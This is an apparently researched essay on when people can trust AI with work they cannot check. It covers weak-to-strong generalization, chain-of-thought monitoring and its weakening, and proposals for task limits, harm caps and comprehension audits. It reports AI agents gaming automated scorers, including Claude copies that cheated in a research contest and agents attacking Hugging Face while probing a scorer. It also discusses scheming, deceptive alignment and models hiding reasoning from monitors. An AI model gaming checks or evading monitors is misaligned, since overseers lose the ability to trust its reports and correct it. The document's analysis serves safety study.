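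Goldman is most hopeful about judging experts by their track records. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculations, but if the astronomer predicts an eclipse for a certain day, the novice can go outside and look. Enough correct predictions give her a reason to believe the astronomer about things she will never observe.

He is more cautious about treating agreement as evidence. Another person's agreement is evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

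Economists study the same problem as a form of fraud. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality buyers cannot judge even after buying them. If a mechanic replaces a gearbox and the car then runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether replacing a cheap part would have fixed it. The mechanic can do too much work, too little, or charge for work he never did.

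In theory, a few rules can keep a mechanic honest. If he is liable for a car that still doesn't run, he won't do too little. If the owner can see which parts he fitted, he can't charge for others. If he earns the same profit on either repair, he has no reason to recommend the wrong one. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested some of these rules in laboratory markets with 936 participants. Liability made a large difference, but letting customers see which treatment they had received made little difference, as did letting sellers build a reputation.

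Even licensed professionals do not always deserve trust. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. In more than a quarter of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment.

### Which supports carry over to AI

An AI system's track record can be much better evidence than a surgeon's, because a developer can run the same system on a thousand old cases, or run it twice on one case with a single detail changed. But the record covers only one version of the system, and only tasks that somebody could check. The astronomer's eclipse predictions come from the same theory as her other claims, so her success with eclipses supports those claims. Nobody knows whether an AI chief executive's skill at pricing and its judgement about closing factories have a common source.

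An AI system's arguments are a poor guide to whether its answer is right, because training on human approval can make wrong answers more persuasive, as it did in the reading experiment described earlier. Agreement between copies of one model adds little evidence, like agreement among the guru's followers. Models from different companies are somewhat more independent, though they learn from much of the same text. A system's own confidence is also a poor guide. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that language models' 99% confidence ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average.

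People also know roughly what tempts a surgeon, such as money, pride or a wish to go home. An AI system isn't paid, but its developer profits from its use, and nobody can yet reliably tell what a system is aiming for. Carlsmith makes a similar point about research in an essay on the same topic as his Anthropic talk. A scientist who reviews a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to do honest work. She may lack that evidence for an AI system, so she has to examine its paper more closely.

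The economists' remedies partly apply to AI. An AI system has no licence to lose, so liability has to fall on a company. Buyers can more easily apply the equal-profits rule, for example by paying a flat fee for a diagnosis and buying the repair from someone else. This removes the seller's motive to recommend unnecessary work but does not make the diagnosis more accurate.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

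Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing exactly how it works, as they once did with aspirin. The philosopher Alex London uses lithium as an example in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that doctors should not reject an accurate AI system merely because nobody can explain its reasoning. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a good trial of a treatment can be a better guide than a good explanation of how it works.

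The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a trial of heart drugs, supports him. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a known warning sign of sudden death, and two drugs suppressed them, so doctors had a clear reason to prescribe the drugs. But over an average of about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

London defends relying on work that nobody understands, but in his example, lithium, researchers had tested the drug's effects on patients. His argument therefore applies to AI whose results people can measure, such as scan readings that surgeons later confirm. That task is checkable by the definition used here. His argument gives much weaker support for releasing a very capable AI system, because nobody can run a trial that first releases it to only half the world.

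A trial of an AI system also covers less than a drug trial. One lithium tablet is chemically the same as the next, but an AI system produces a different output for each case, and its developer may replace it within months. London wants hospitals to use such systems only for tasks on which researchers have tested them.

### Judging the process instead of the output

Carlsmith separates two ways of evaluating work. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a string theory textbook written by some professors is accurate. She could study the book, which is output-focused evaluation, or find out who the professors are and how they wrote and reviewed it, which is process-focused evaluation. People usually mix the two, and they rely more on the process when they are less able to judge the output.

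In the formula for accepted work, a check on outputs lowers *b*, the false acceptance rate, while evidence about the process helps to estimate *g*, the share of outputs that are good before anyone looks at them. If *g* is 0.95, a director who accepts everything unread will be right 95% of the time. That would be enough even for the task with a threshold of 0.913 in the decision model, but a *g* of 0.9 would not be.

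However, *g* has to be right for the task in question. Directors who confirm 3,000 of an AI system's pricing decisions learn a lot about *g* for pricing. But those decisions are not a random sample of its decisions about mergers, so no statistical rule justifies using the same figure for mergers. Carlsmith therefore treats process-focused evaluation as a problem of generalisation, or how behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

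To study whether an AI can be trusted without checking its work, researchers can experiment on its behaviour or examine its internal workings. Carlsmith also considers training an AI to imitate a trusted researcher, whom he calls Bob, until people can trust it as they trust Bob. They could test the AI by comparing its output with work of Bob's that they had left out of the training data. Carlsmith says it is very much an open question whether this would work, because Bob may not have written enough to train on and nobody can train an AI on his thoughts.

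A scheming system would undermine much of this evidence, because it could behave well in every experiment. Carlsmith therefore thinks ruling out scheming is an especially important part of judging the process. Reaching his target of AI as good as the best human researchers would make many more experiments on generalisation possible, but it would not show how a far more capable system would behave.

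### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A capable model trained on flawed human judgements might copy the flaws, or it might learn what the people were trying to teach and do that better than they could. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the second outcome in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak AI model in place of the humans. Their strongest model was GPT-4.

They first trained a small model on a task with known answers and had it label new examples, with plenty of mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the right answers, to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

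$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels 75%, and the copy trained on the right answers 90%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the copy, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that gave the same answers as its supervisor, including the mistakes, would score 0.

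Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to 0 with the weakest supervisors and above 0.4 when student and supervisor were closer in size. On predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, it was usually about 0.1. Developers rely on that last task in RLHF, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

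Adding a reward for the student's confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels, improved the results on language questions. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method did not help in every case, and it can work only if the student's own answers are better than the labels.

The usual explanation is that the large model already has most of the skill from its first stage of training, so the labels only have to show it which skill to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a mathematical model of this, in which the student learns the supervisor's task while keeping knowledge the supervisor never had. If this is right, weak labels can draw out an existing ability but do little to create a new one. That may be enough for alignment, where developers want a model to use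 what it knows honestly.

Burns and colleagues list two reasons why real overseers may do worse. First, GPT-4 learned from text in which people had already answered similar questions well, whereas no text contains superhuman answers. Second, future models may have learned human habits so thoroughly that they easily imitate human mistakes, whereas a large model has not learned a small model's mistakes in this way. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did.

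Even so, the student copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to fit those mistakes. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR on language questions by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers could find the peak only by looking at the right answers.

### What the newer experiments add

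One way to reduce copying is to discard the weak model's answers that are most likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal activity, whether each answer was right, then trained stronger models on only the answers the network rated highest. On multiple-choice science and general knowledge questions, five of the eight stronger models did about as well as models trained on the correct answers, and one did significantly better. The method helped even when the weak model solved fewer than one in twenty problems from a hard maths competition.

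Their results also show how PGR can overstate how well a method works. Their weakest Qwen model answered 52.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Their largest answered 79.4% correctly before any extra training and 87.0% after training on the right answers. The formula above would already give the large model a PGR of 0.78 before that training, though no supervisor had taught it anything. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score.

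The network needs practice on questions with known answers, and it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. This seriously limits its use for work that humans cannot check. A network trained to recognise bad answers in science quizzes may be useful for other quizzes, but there is no reliably labelled collection of factory closures from which it could learn to recognise bad ones.

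Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gave the problem to AI. Two researchers first spent seven days adjusting earlier methods on a set of chat comparisons and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new maths questions and 0.47 on new coding questions.

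Anthropic tried one of Claude's methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no significant improvement. The company's announcement described this method as the most effective, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that it had scored 0.78. So the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at full scale.

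Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak supervisor. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but ran them to find out. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

The copies of Claude could submit as many attempts as they liked to a program that held the right answers and returned a score. Nobody could build such a program for an uncheckable task. Anthropic hopes to find methods on checkable tasks that also work on fuzzy ones, and suggests training Claude this way to plan research projects. The fall from 0.94 on maths to 0.47 on coding suggests how much less effective a method can become on a different kind of task, and on a fuzzy task the drop would be hard to notice.

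Developers could also skip the flawed labels, train a model only on easy tasks that people can judge reliably, and rely on it for hard ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

How a model reasons may matter, as well as what it learns from. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models with few examples, with faulty scores, or with substitutes for real scores. Some models learned skills that carried over to new problems, while others only memorised. The best predictor of which would happen was whether a model's written steps had supported its answers before this training began. Teaching a small model from worked examples beforehand allowed it to learn in all three settings, where it had previously failed. A model's written steps may therefore be evidence of whether its skills will generalise, if those steps reflect how it reaches its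 answers.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer who cannot judge a decision may still be able to read this text for signs of dishonesty, or have another AI system do so. For example, a company's directors may not know whether closing a factory was wise, but they would understand reasoning in which their AI chief executive planned to mislead a regulator.

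*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks they have to. For each piece of text it produces, a language model passes information through a fixed series of layers, and during that pass a later layer cannot send anything back to an earlier one. An earlier layer can use a later layer's result only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the written text.

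"Chain of Thought Monitorability" had more than 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It reported that misbehaving models had often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". It also called this opportunity to detect misbehavior fragile. If developers punish suspicious thoughts during training, a model may learn to leave them out. Training that rewards only results may let the written reasoning drift away from ordinary language. New designs might let models do long reasoning internally, with nothing for people to read.

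OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests in 24 settings. In one type, researchers planted a hint in a question and checked whether a monitor could tell from the model's reasoning that the hint had changed its answer. In another, they used maths problems that can be solved in only a few ways and asked the monitor which one the model had used. In a third, they asked the monitor to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model had cheated.

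Monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that read only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned longer were easier to monitor, and two large training runs did little to make monitoring harder. But monitors did poorly on a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, which is a serious gap for anyone who takes advice from AI.

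OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". Asking a model follow-up questions also made monitoring easier, and its private reasoning about those questions revealed more than its answers.

The absence of a flag from a monitor is evidence of good behaviour only if misbehaviour would leave something for the monitor to find. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in one decision in 100, and the monitor catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If the monitor doesn't flag a decision, the chance that the system misbehaved falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But if the system can misbehave without writing anything suspicious, the monitor flags those cases no more often than innocent ones, and the chance stays at 1%. Korbak and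 colleagues warn that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety on tasks a model could do without writing its reasoning down.

Monitoring can also miss honest mistakes. If the AI chief executive closes the factory because it misjudges demand, its reasoning will contain nothing suspicious. The physicists who believed in the aether would have passed any test of their sincerity. Overseers can therefore learn from a system's reasoning that it is not deceiving them, but they need other evidence that it is competent.

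### Why OpenAI expects to rely on it less

Pachocki, a co-author of the 2025 paper, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons.

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so they can no longer keep all the reasoning free from training pressure.
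- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning at all.

The last reason undermines the argument that hard tasks force models to write out their reasoning, since a task that once needed written steps may no longer need them. The second reason is a change from OpenAI's earlier results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which had treated the models' poor control as reassuring.

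The change is visible in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, monitoring was substantially less effective for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki describes Astra as significantly better aligned than Sol. Both statements may be true, but weaker monitoring gives OpenAI and outsiders less evidence that Astra is better aligned.

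Pachocki does not think the problems are necessarily insurmountable. He hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity. These monitors would not depend on what the model writes, but someone would have to show that they can detect deception that nobody planted deliberately. For now, he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

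### A theorem about accuracy and trust

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) gives a mathematical proof that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under strict definitions of these terms.

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
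- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Its simplest form concerns an AI system that always answers when asked whether a given program will stop on every input. A person writes a program, *G*, that takes any program *P* as input. *G* queries the AI system about whether *P* always stops. If the system answers yes, *G* runs *P* on *P*'s own code. Otherwise, *G* stops at once.

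If the AI system is accurate, *G* always stops, because it runs only programs that stop. But the system cannot answer yes when asked whether *G* always stops. If it did, each run of *G* on its own code would get that yes and start another run, so *G* would never stop and the answer would be false. The system can't answer no either, since *G* does stop, so it has to answer "don't know". People who trust the system can complete the short proof that *G* always stops, and so they can solve a problem that the system cannot.

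Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other questions about programs, including whether a program ever enters a state that people have defined as harmful. They also extend it to systems that give probabilities instead of certain answers. Even if those probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.25, the system must abstain on some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

The proof produces a few peculiar problems that refer to the AI system itself. A system could be accurate and trusted, abstain on those problems, and still surpass people at medicine, law and nearly all of mathematics. Its developers could teach it to solve the problem built from the old version, but someone could then build another from the new version. A second AI system that assumed the first was accurate could complete the same proof, so the gap is not specific to humans.

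In this theorem, trust is only the assumption that the AI system is accurate, which people may make for good reasons, for bad ones or by mistake. If the system is in fact inaccurate, their proof about *G* fails because it relies on that assumption. The theorem therefore can't help the company's directors decide whether to believe their AI chief executive about the factory. It does mean that a system that never errs would sometimes have to say that it doesn't know, even when a person could settle the question.

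## Whether a limit on tasks could hold

A developer that can neither check a task nor justify trusting an AI system with it can still decline to build AI for it. A task limit would require every developer to do this, including those that expect to profit by going ahead. The limit would be of little use if it did not remove the main danger, or if developers could break it profitably and in secret.

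### Limiting tasks or limiting ability

Christiano's main objection to Krueger was that a task limit regulates the wrong thing. In the discussion of *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, he wrote that it matters a lot whether AI systems are smart enough to run a company, and much less whether anyone tries to use them to run one. A misaligned system that capable can plan, persuade and exploit mistakes even if its owners only use it to answer letters.

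He called this situation unstable because anyone able to fine-tune the system (train it a little further for a new purpose) could cause a catastrophe, and so could a small quirk in its behaviour. A task limit would therefore have to bind everyone with access to the system for as long as the system existed.

Christiano also thought a task limit could make training more dangerous. If developers keep building smarter systems but train them only on tasks with feedback from the world, such as profits or test results, the systems will become better at predicting and manipulating whatever the developers measure. He expected this to end in catastrophic reward hacking, or in deceptive alignment, where a misaligned system behaves well during training so it can pursue its own aims later.

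The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this worry. OpenAI's agents were taking an automatically scored security test, and METR investigated and concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to find out how the scorer worked. Although a program could score the test, the task was not checkable in the sense used here, because the score did not reveal the agents' methods before they did harm.

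Christiano's objection is strong against a limit that allows any task with a measurable result, since a developer could then train an AI chief executive on profit. It is weaker against Krueger's version, which requires people to judge the system's behaviour competently. Training each step on people's advance approval, as MONA does, would also remove some of the incentive to manipulate results. But neither remedy deals with a dangerous system doing a harmless job.

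For that reason Christiano preferred a norm against creating systems smart enough to take over the world. He thought the case was even stronger for people who worry mostly about deceptive alignment, because training bigger models seemed to him by far the largest source of that risk, while making models of a fixed size more useful seemed a plausible way to reduce it. A task limit alone would let developers build ever larger models, as long as they didn't train them to do complex work.

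Part of his disagreement was tactical. He would not have opposed a consensus that developers may train language models but should not give them complicated work. But he opposed trying to protect such a consensus by telling researchers not to align systems for complex tasks.

Krueger replied that the two limits are compatible. He expected them to succeed or fail together, because both depend on whether humanity is worried enough about AI and coordinated enough to act. He also thought the training method mattered more than Christiano thought. If developers avoided reinforcement learning and other methods that seem designed to produce agents, they would probably not get agents for a long time, if ever.

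Another participant doubted this. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A short program could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the action with software tools, report the result and ask again. The oracle and the program together would be an agent. Krueger said he had meant to rule out this kind of engineering as well. The participant answered that somebody would do it even if careful developers did not, and Krueger agreed.

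Despite Krueger's hopes, developers now train their leading models with reinforcement learning, and Anthropic alone runs tens of thousands of agents at a time. His point about training could still justify a rule, but the rule would have to reverse normal industry practice.

His claim that the limits would succeed together is plausible, but it does not settle which one to ask for. The choice matters most if there is enough political support for only one. A capability limit would protect people from more dangers, because it covers theft, misuse and systems that go beyond their instructions. Developers might accept a task limit more readily, because they could keep selling stronger models. A task limit would also give them somewhat less reason to build a system that could run a company. That effect may be small, because programming and mathematics are largely checkable, and developers already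 have strong reasons to improve the planning and reasoning those subjects require.

Both limits face the argument that if careful developers hold back, others will go ahead. Krueger accepted that this sometimes justifies research he would otherwise discourage, but he urged extreme caution in using the argument. He pointed out that it suddenly stops applying at tipping points, where one person's choice has a large effect on norms. For example, if four of the five leading developers had refused to sell AI chief executives, the fifth could hardly claim that its decision made no difference.

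### Why unchecked work can pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic model of the pressure on such a rule. For each task, they compare what it costs to have AI do the work with what it costs to have a person verify it. In the simplest version of the model, these costs are

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K} \qquad\qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t(i)}{S}$$

The cost to automate, *c*ₐ, depends on how hard task *i* is to automate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and on *K*, which combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on. The cost to verify, *c*ₕ, depends on the wage *w*, the verifier's experience *S*, and the time *t* before it becomes clear whether the work was good. Using AI is worthwhile for a firm if *c*ₐ is below the wage. The firm can afford to verify the work if *c*ₕ is below *B*, the most it is willing to pay for verification.

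Suppose the wage is 100, experience is 10 and the budget is 50. Verifying a task costs 10 if its quality becomes clear after one month, and 200 if that takes 20 months. The firm can afford to verify only tasks whose quality becomes clear in less than five months. The delay counts as a cost even if the reading takes an hour, because someone is responsible for any undetected error in the meantime.

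The thresholds for automation and verification divide tasks into four zones. The percentages below are invented and based on the assumption that the firm can afford to verify 40% of tasks at every level of difficulty.

| Zone | Is AI cheap enough? | Can the firm afford to verify? | Share of tasks if AI is cheap enough for 30% | If 60% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 12% | 24% | 40% |
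| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 18% | 36% | 60% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 42% | 24% | 0% |

A task limit would roughly confine AI to the safe industrial zone. As AI becomes cheaper, that zone grows, but in this example the runaway risk zone grows faster. Firms under the limit would therefore give up more and more work that AI could do cheaply.

The cost to verify falls slowly in the model and may even rise, because people gain experience by doing the work themselves. If they spend a share *T* of their time on routine work and a share *P* on deliberate practice, and lose a fraction *d* of their experience each year, their experience settles at

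$$S = \frac{T+P}{d}$$

If people spend 50% of their time on routine work, do no deliberate practice and lose 10% of their experience each year, their experience settles at 5. If AI takes over enough of the routine work that they spend only 20% of their time on it, their experience falls to 2, and every task takes two and a half times as much effort to verify. To prevent this, they would have to use the 30% of their time that AI freed for deliberate practice.

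Catalini and colleagues conclude from these formulas that AI becomes cheap enough for every task as *K* grows without limit. They also find that the share of tasks firms both automate and verify can never exceed the share people can afford to verify, and that a larger budget, faster feedback or more practice can only increase the share people can verify.

Other conclusions follow almost directly from the model's assumptions. It assumes that people do less routine work as AI improves, that firms use AI wherever it is cheap enough, and that AI systems become less aligned in proportion to the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify. The finding that a wider gap worsens alignment therefore restates the last of these assumptions. The model also fixes the wage and the verification budget in advance, so no firm in the core model decides how much to verify.

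This last omission matters for the claim that unverified work can profit a firm while making society worse off. Catalini and colleagues explain the incentive later in the paper, in what they describe as a sketch that they plan to formalise in an updated version. An example can supply the missing decision. Suppose verifying a task costs 30 and would prevent a 1% chance of harm worth 10,000. The expected harm is 100, so society gains from the check. If the firm would bear only a tenth of the harm, the check would save it 10, which is less than the check costs, so it would leave the work unchecked. If the law made it bear 40% of the harm, the check would save it 40, so it would pay for the check.

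Moderate evidence supports the assumption about experience. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of peers. These figures measure jobs, not expertise. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin that come closer to measuring expertise. Programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood it less well, and on average they were not significantly more efficient.

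In the model, whether training more experts would help depends on how fast their wages rise with experience. In the core version, a verifier with twice the experience costs half as much per task. But according to the paper, experts' wages may rise faster than their experience. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, that verifier costs 41% more per task, and more expertise would widen the runaway risk zone instead of shrinking it.

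As an alternative to banning tasks, the paper proposes a cap on expected harm. If alignment is *τ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and people verify a share *s* of the work, then a cap of *X* on harm allows an amount of AI work of at most

$$\frac{X}{(1-\tau)(1-s)}$$

With a harm cap of 3, alignment of 0.9 and 40% of the work verified, a firm could use 50 units of AI work. If it verified 70%, it could use 100 units. This cap would be more flexible than a task limit, because a firm could do some uncheckable work and could use more AI if it checked more of the rest. But someone would have to estimate how well aligned the AI is on work that nobody checks. If its alignment were actually 0.7 instead of 0.9, the 50 units would cause three times the permitted harm.

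### Laws that ask for human understanding

Some laws already depend on whether people can understand an AI system or its advice, but they do not restrict AI to tasks that people can check. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article does not clearly specify how much understanding this requires.

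The EU has postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

A system could satisfy Article 14 even if nobody can check its work. A recruiter might know how often a hiring system makes mistakes, understand its score for an applicant and be free to overrule it, as the article requires. She still might not know whether the person it rejected would have been good at the job, and so might not know when to overrule it.

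American law on medical software comes closer to a check on individual outputs. Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has been exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them to diagnose or treat a patient. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, even if it meets this condition.

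In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on the exemption. In its 2022 guidance, the agency had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

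Software that fails these conditions is still legal, but it falls under the rules for medical devices, which may require its maker to provide evidence that it is safe and effective. The law therefore allows software into clinics if a clinician can review each recommendation or if the product is regulated as a device. A task limit could work similarly for AI whose results people can test in trials, but regulating the product would help little with a decision that people make only once.

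Both laws depend on what an overseer is *able* to do, but a clinician with 40 patients to see may accept every recommendation without reading the reasons. Regulators could roughly estimate how often this happens by planting errors in the recommendations.

American banks have long had to document and test the mathematical models they use, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, the 2026 revision of the regulators' guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Rules that apply only when a company releases a system to the public also do not cover the research it does with unreleased models.

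### Auditing what researchers understand

In an October 2026 paper, Bodkin and colleagues propose a rule for that research based on comprehension audits. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it. The people who directed the work and accepted its results would have to answer for all of it, even if hundreds of AI agents did most of it.

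The audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. The team gets short notice so that it cannot easily catch up on work it never understood. During the meeting, which might last 90 minutes, the team may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. Somebody on the team must be able to explain each important aspect, in a depth that depends on the subject, but no one person has to know everything.

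| Tier | What the team has to explain |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the causes of their behaviour, only as far as the industry understands them |

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a gap, or fail. After a failure, the company has to pause all releases of systems that depend on the work, including internal releases, until the team shows that it understands. If failures recur, the responsible unit loses its authority to release systems and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in force in the meantime. A team that delays the meeting too long faces the same restrictions until the meeting takes place.

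Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If teams would fail on a quarter of it, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they would probably miss a single dangerous change. If a company had 1,000 pieces of work, including one that nobody understood, 17 audits would have a 1.7% chance of selecting it.

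Bodkin and colleagues studied public software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI to find out whether people are reviewing code less carefully. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were widely used, with the three quarters up to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because many programmers who use AI leave no trace of it.

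The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than at the start of 2024. Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but they wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines as before. For changes made with AI, the comment rate fell to 36% of its 2024 level. Reviewers gave the least attention to accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, usually with automated tools. The share of these accounts' changes that reviewers looked at fell from about half in 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

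These figures don't show that reviewers became lazy. If the figures for code and comments described the same work, reviewers would be writing about 30% more comments than before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Reviewers may also comment less because automatic tools now catch the simple errors. The projects are public, so the figures are only indirect evidence about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

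Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading standards are immature and that auditors may hesitate to fail a company whose cooperation they depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-level access, which would make audits practical, but neither has agreed to let the evaluators test what its staff understand.

An audit of this kind also differs from a task limit. It could stop a company from using a mathematical result with a sound computer-checked proof if nobody on the team could explain the argument. But a team could pass by explaining a safety experiment perfectly, even if no expert could tell whether the experiment shows that the next system is safe. The tier for limited understanding also exempts researchers from explaining behaviour that nobody in the industry can explain, and that behaviour may be dangerous.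 The audit would be most useful for preventing a company from claiming that people control its work when they approve it but no longer understand it.

### Limiting a combination of abilities

Another proposal falls between a task limit and a general capability limit. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would stop developers from building systems with all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and encourage them to build what he calls Tool AI.

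Under Aguirre's proposal, a program that predicts protein shapes can be superhuman because it is narrow and does not act by itself. A general research assistant could also be very capable if people directed its work. An AI chief executive would need to be general, autonomous and highly capable to do its job well, so the proposal would rule it out even if its developers never put it in charge of anything. Aguirre agrees with Christiano on this point, although his proposal allows more kinds of systems than a limit on ability alone would.

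His reasons also go beyond misalignment. Even a system that reliably did what its owners wanted could concentrate power in a few companies, replace most human work or provoke a war between states that feared being left behind. Better methods of checking would therefore not remove his objection, though they would let developers build AI for more tasks under a task limit.

He proposes four kinds of rules.

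- Governments would track the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems.
- They would set hard caps on both, with security features in AI chips to help enforce them.
- Developers who combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning that they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability.
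- The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone built them.

In the model by Catalini and colleagues, strict liability would raise the budget for verification by making firms pay for more of the harm, at least where they could afford to.

A limit on combinations is weak mainly because autonomy is easy to add. The oracle in Krueger's discussion had no autonomy until somebody put it inside a short program that acted on its answers. A developer could obey the rule by selling a general and highly intelligent system that only answers questions, and a customer could then add autonomy in an afternoon. Caps on the computing power used to run systems would help by limiting how fast and at what scale the customer's agent could operate. But the customer would still have an agent, so the rule would also have to limit intelligence or generality directly.

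### How anyone would know

States that agreed to either limit would want evidence that the others were complying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper does not specify exactly which research the halt would prohibit, and many of the measures could also help enforce a task limit or a capability limit.

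Inspectors cannot yet test a model and certify that it is within a capability limit. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Scher therefore treats an unexpected rise in measured ability as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

Computing power is easier to verify because large data centres are hard to hide, but it is an imperfect measure of ability. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, after five years a fixed cap would allow systems that would originally have needed 32 times the cap. Scher therefore wants to restrict research on better methods as well as the use of chips.

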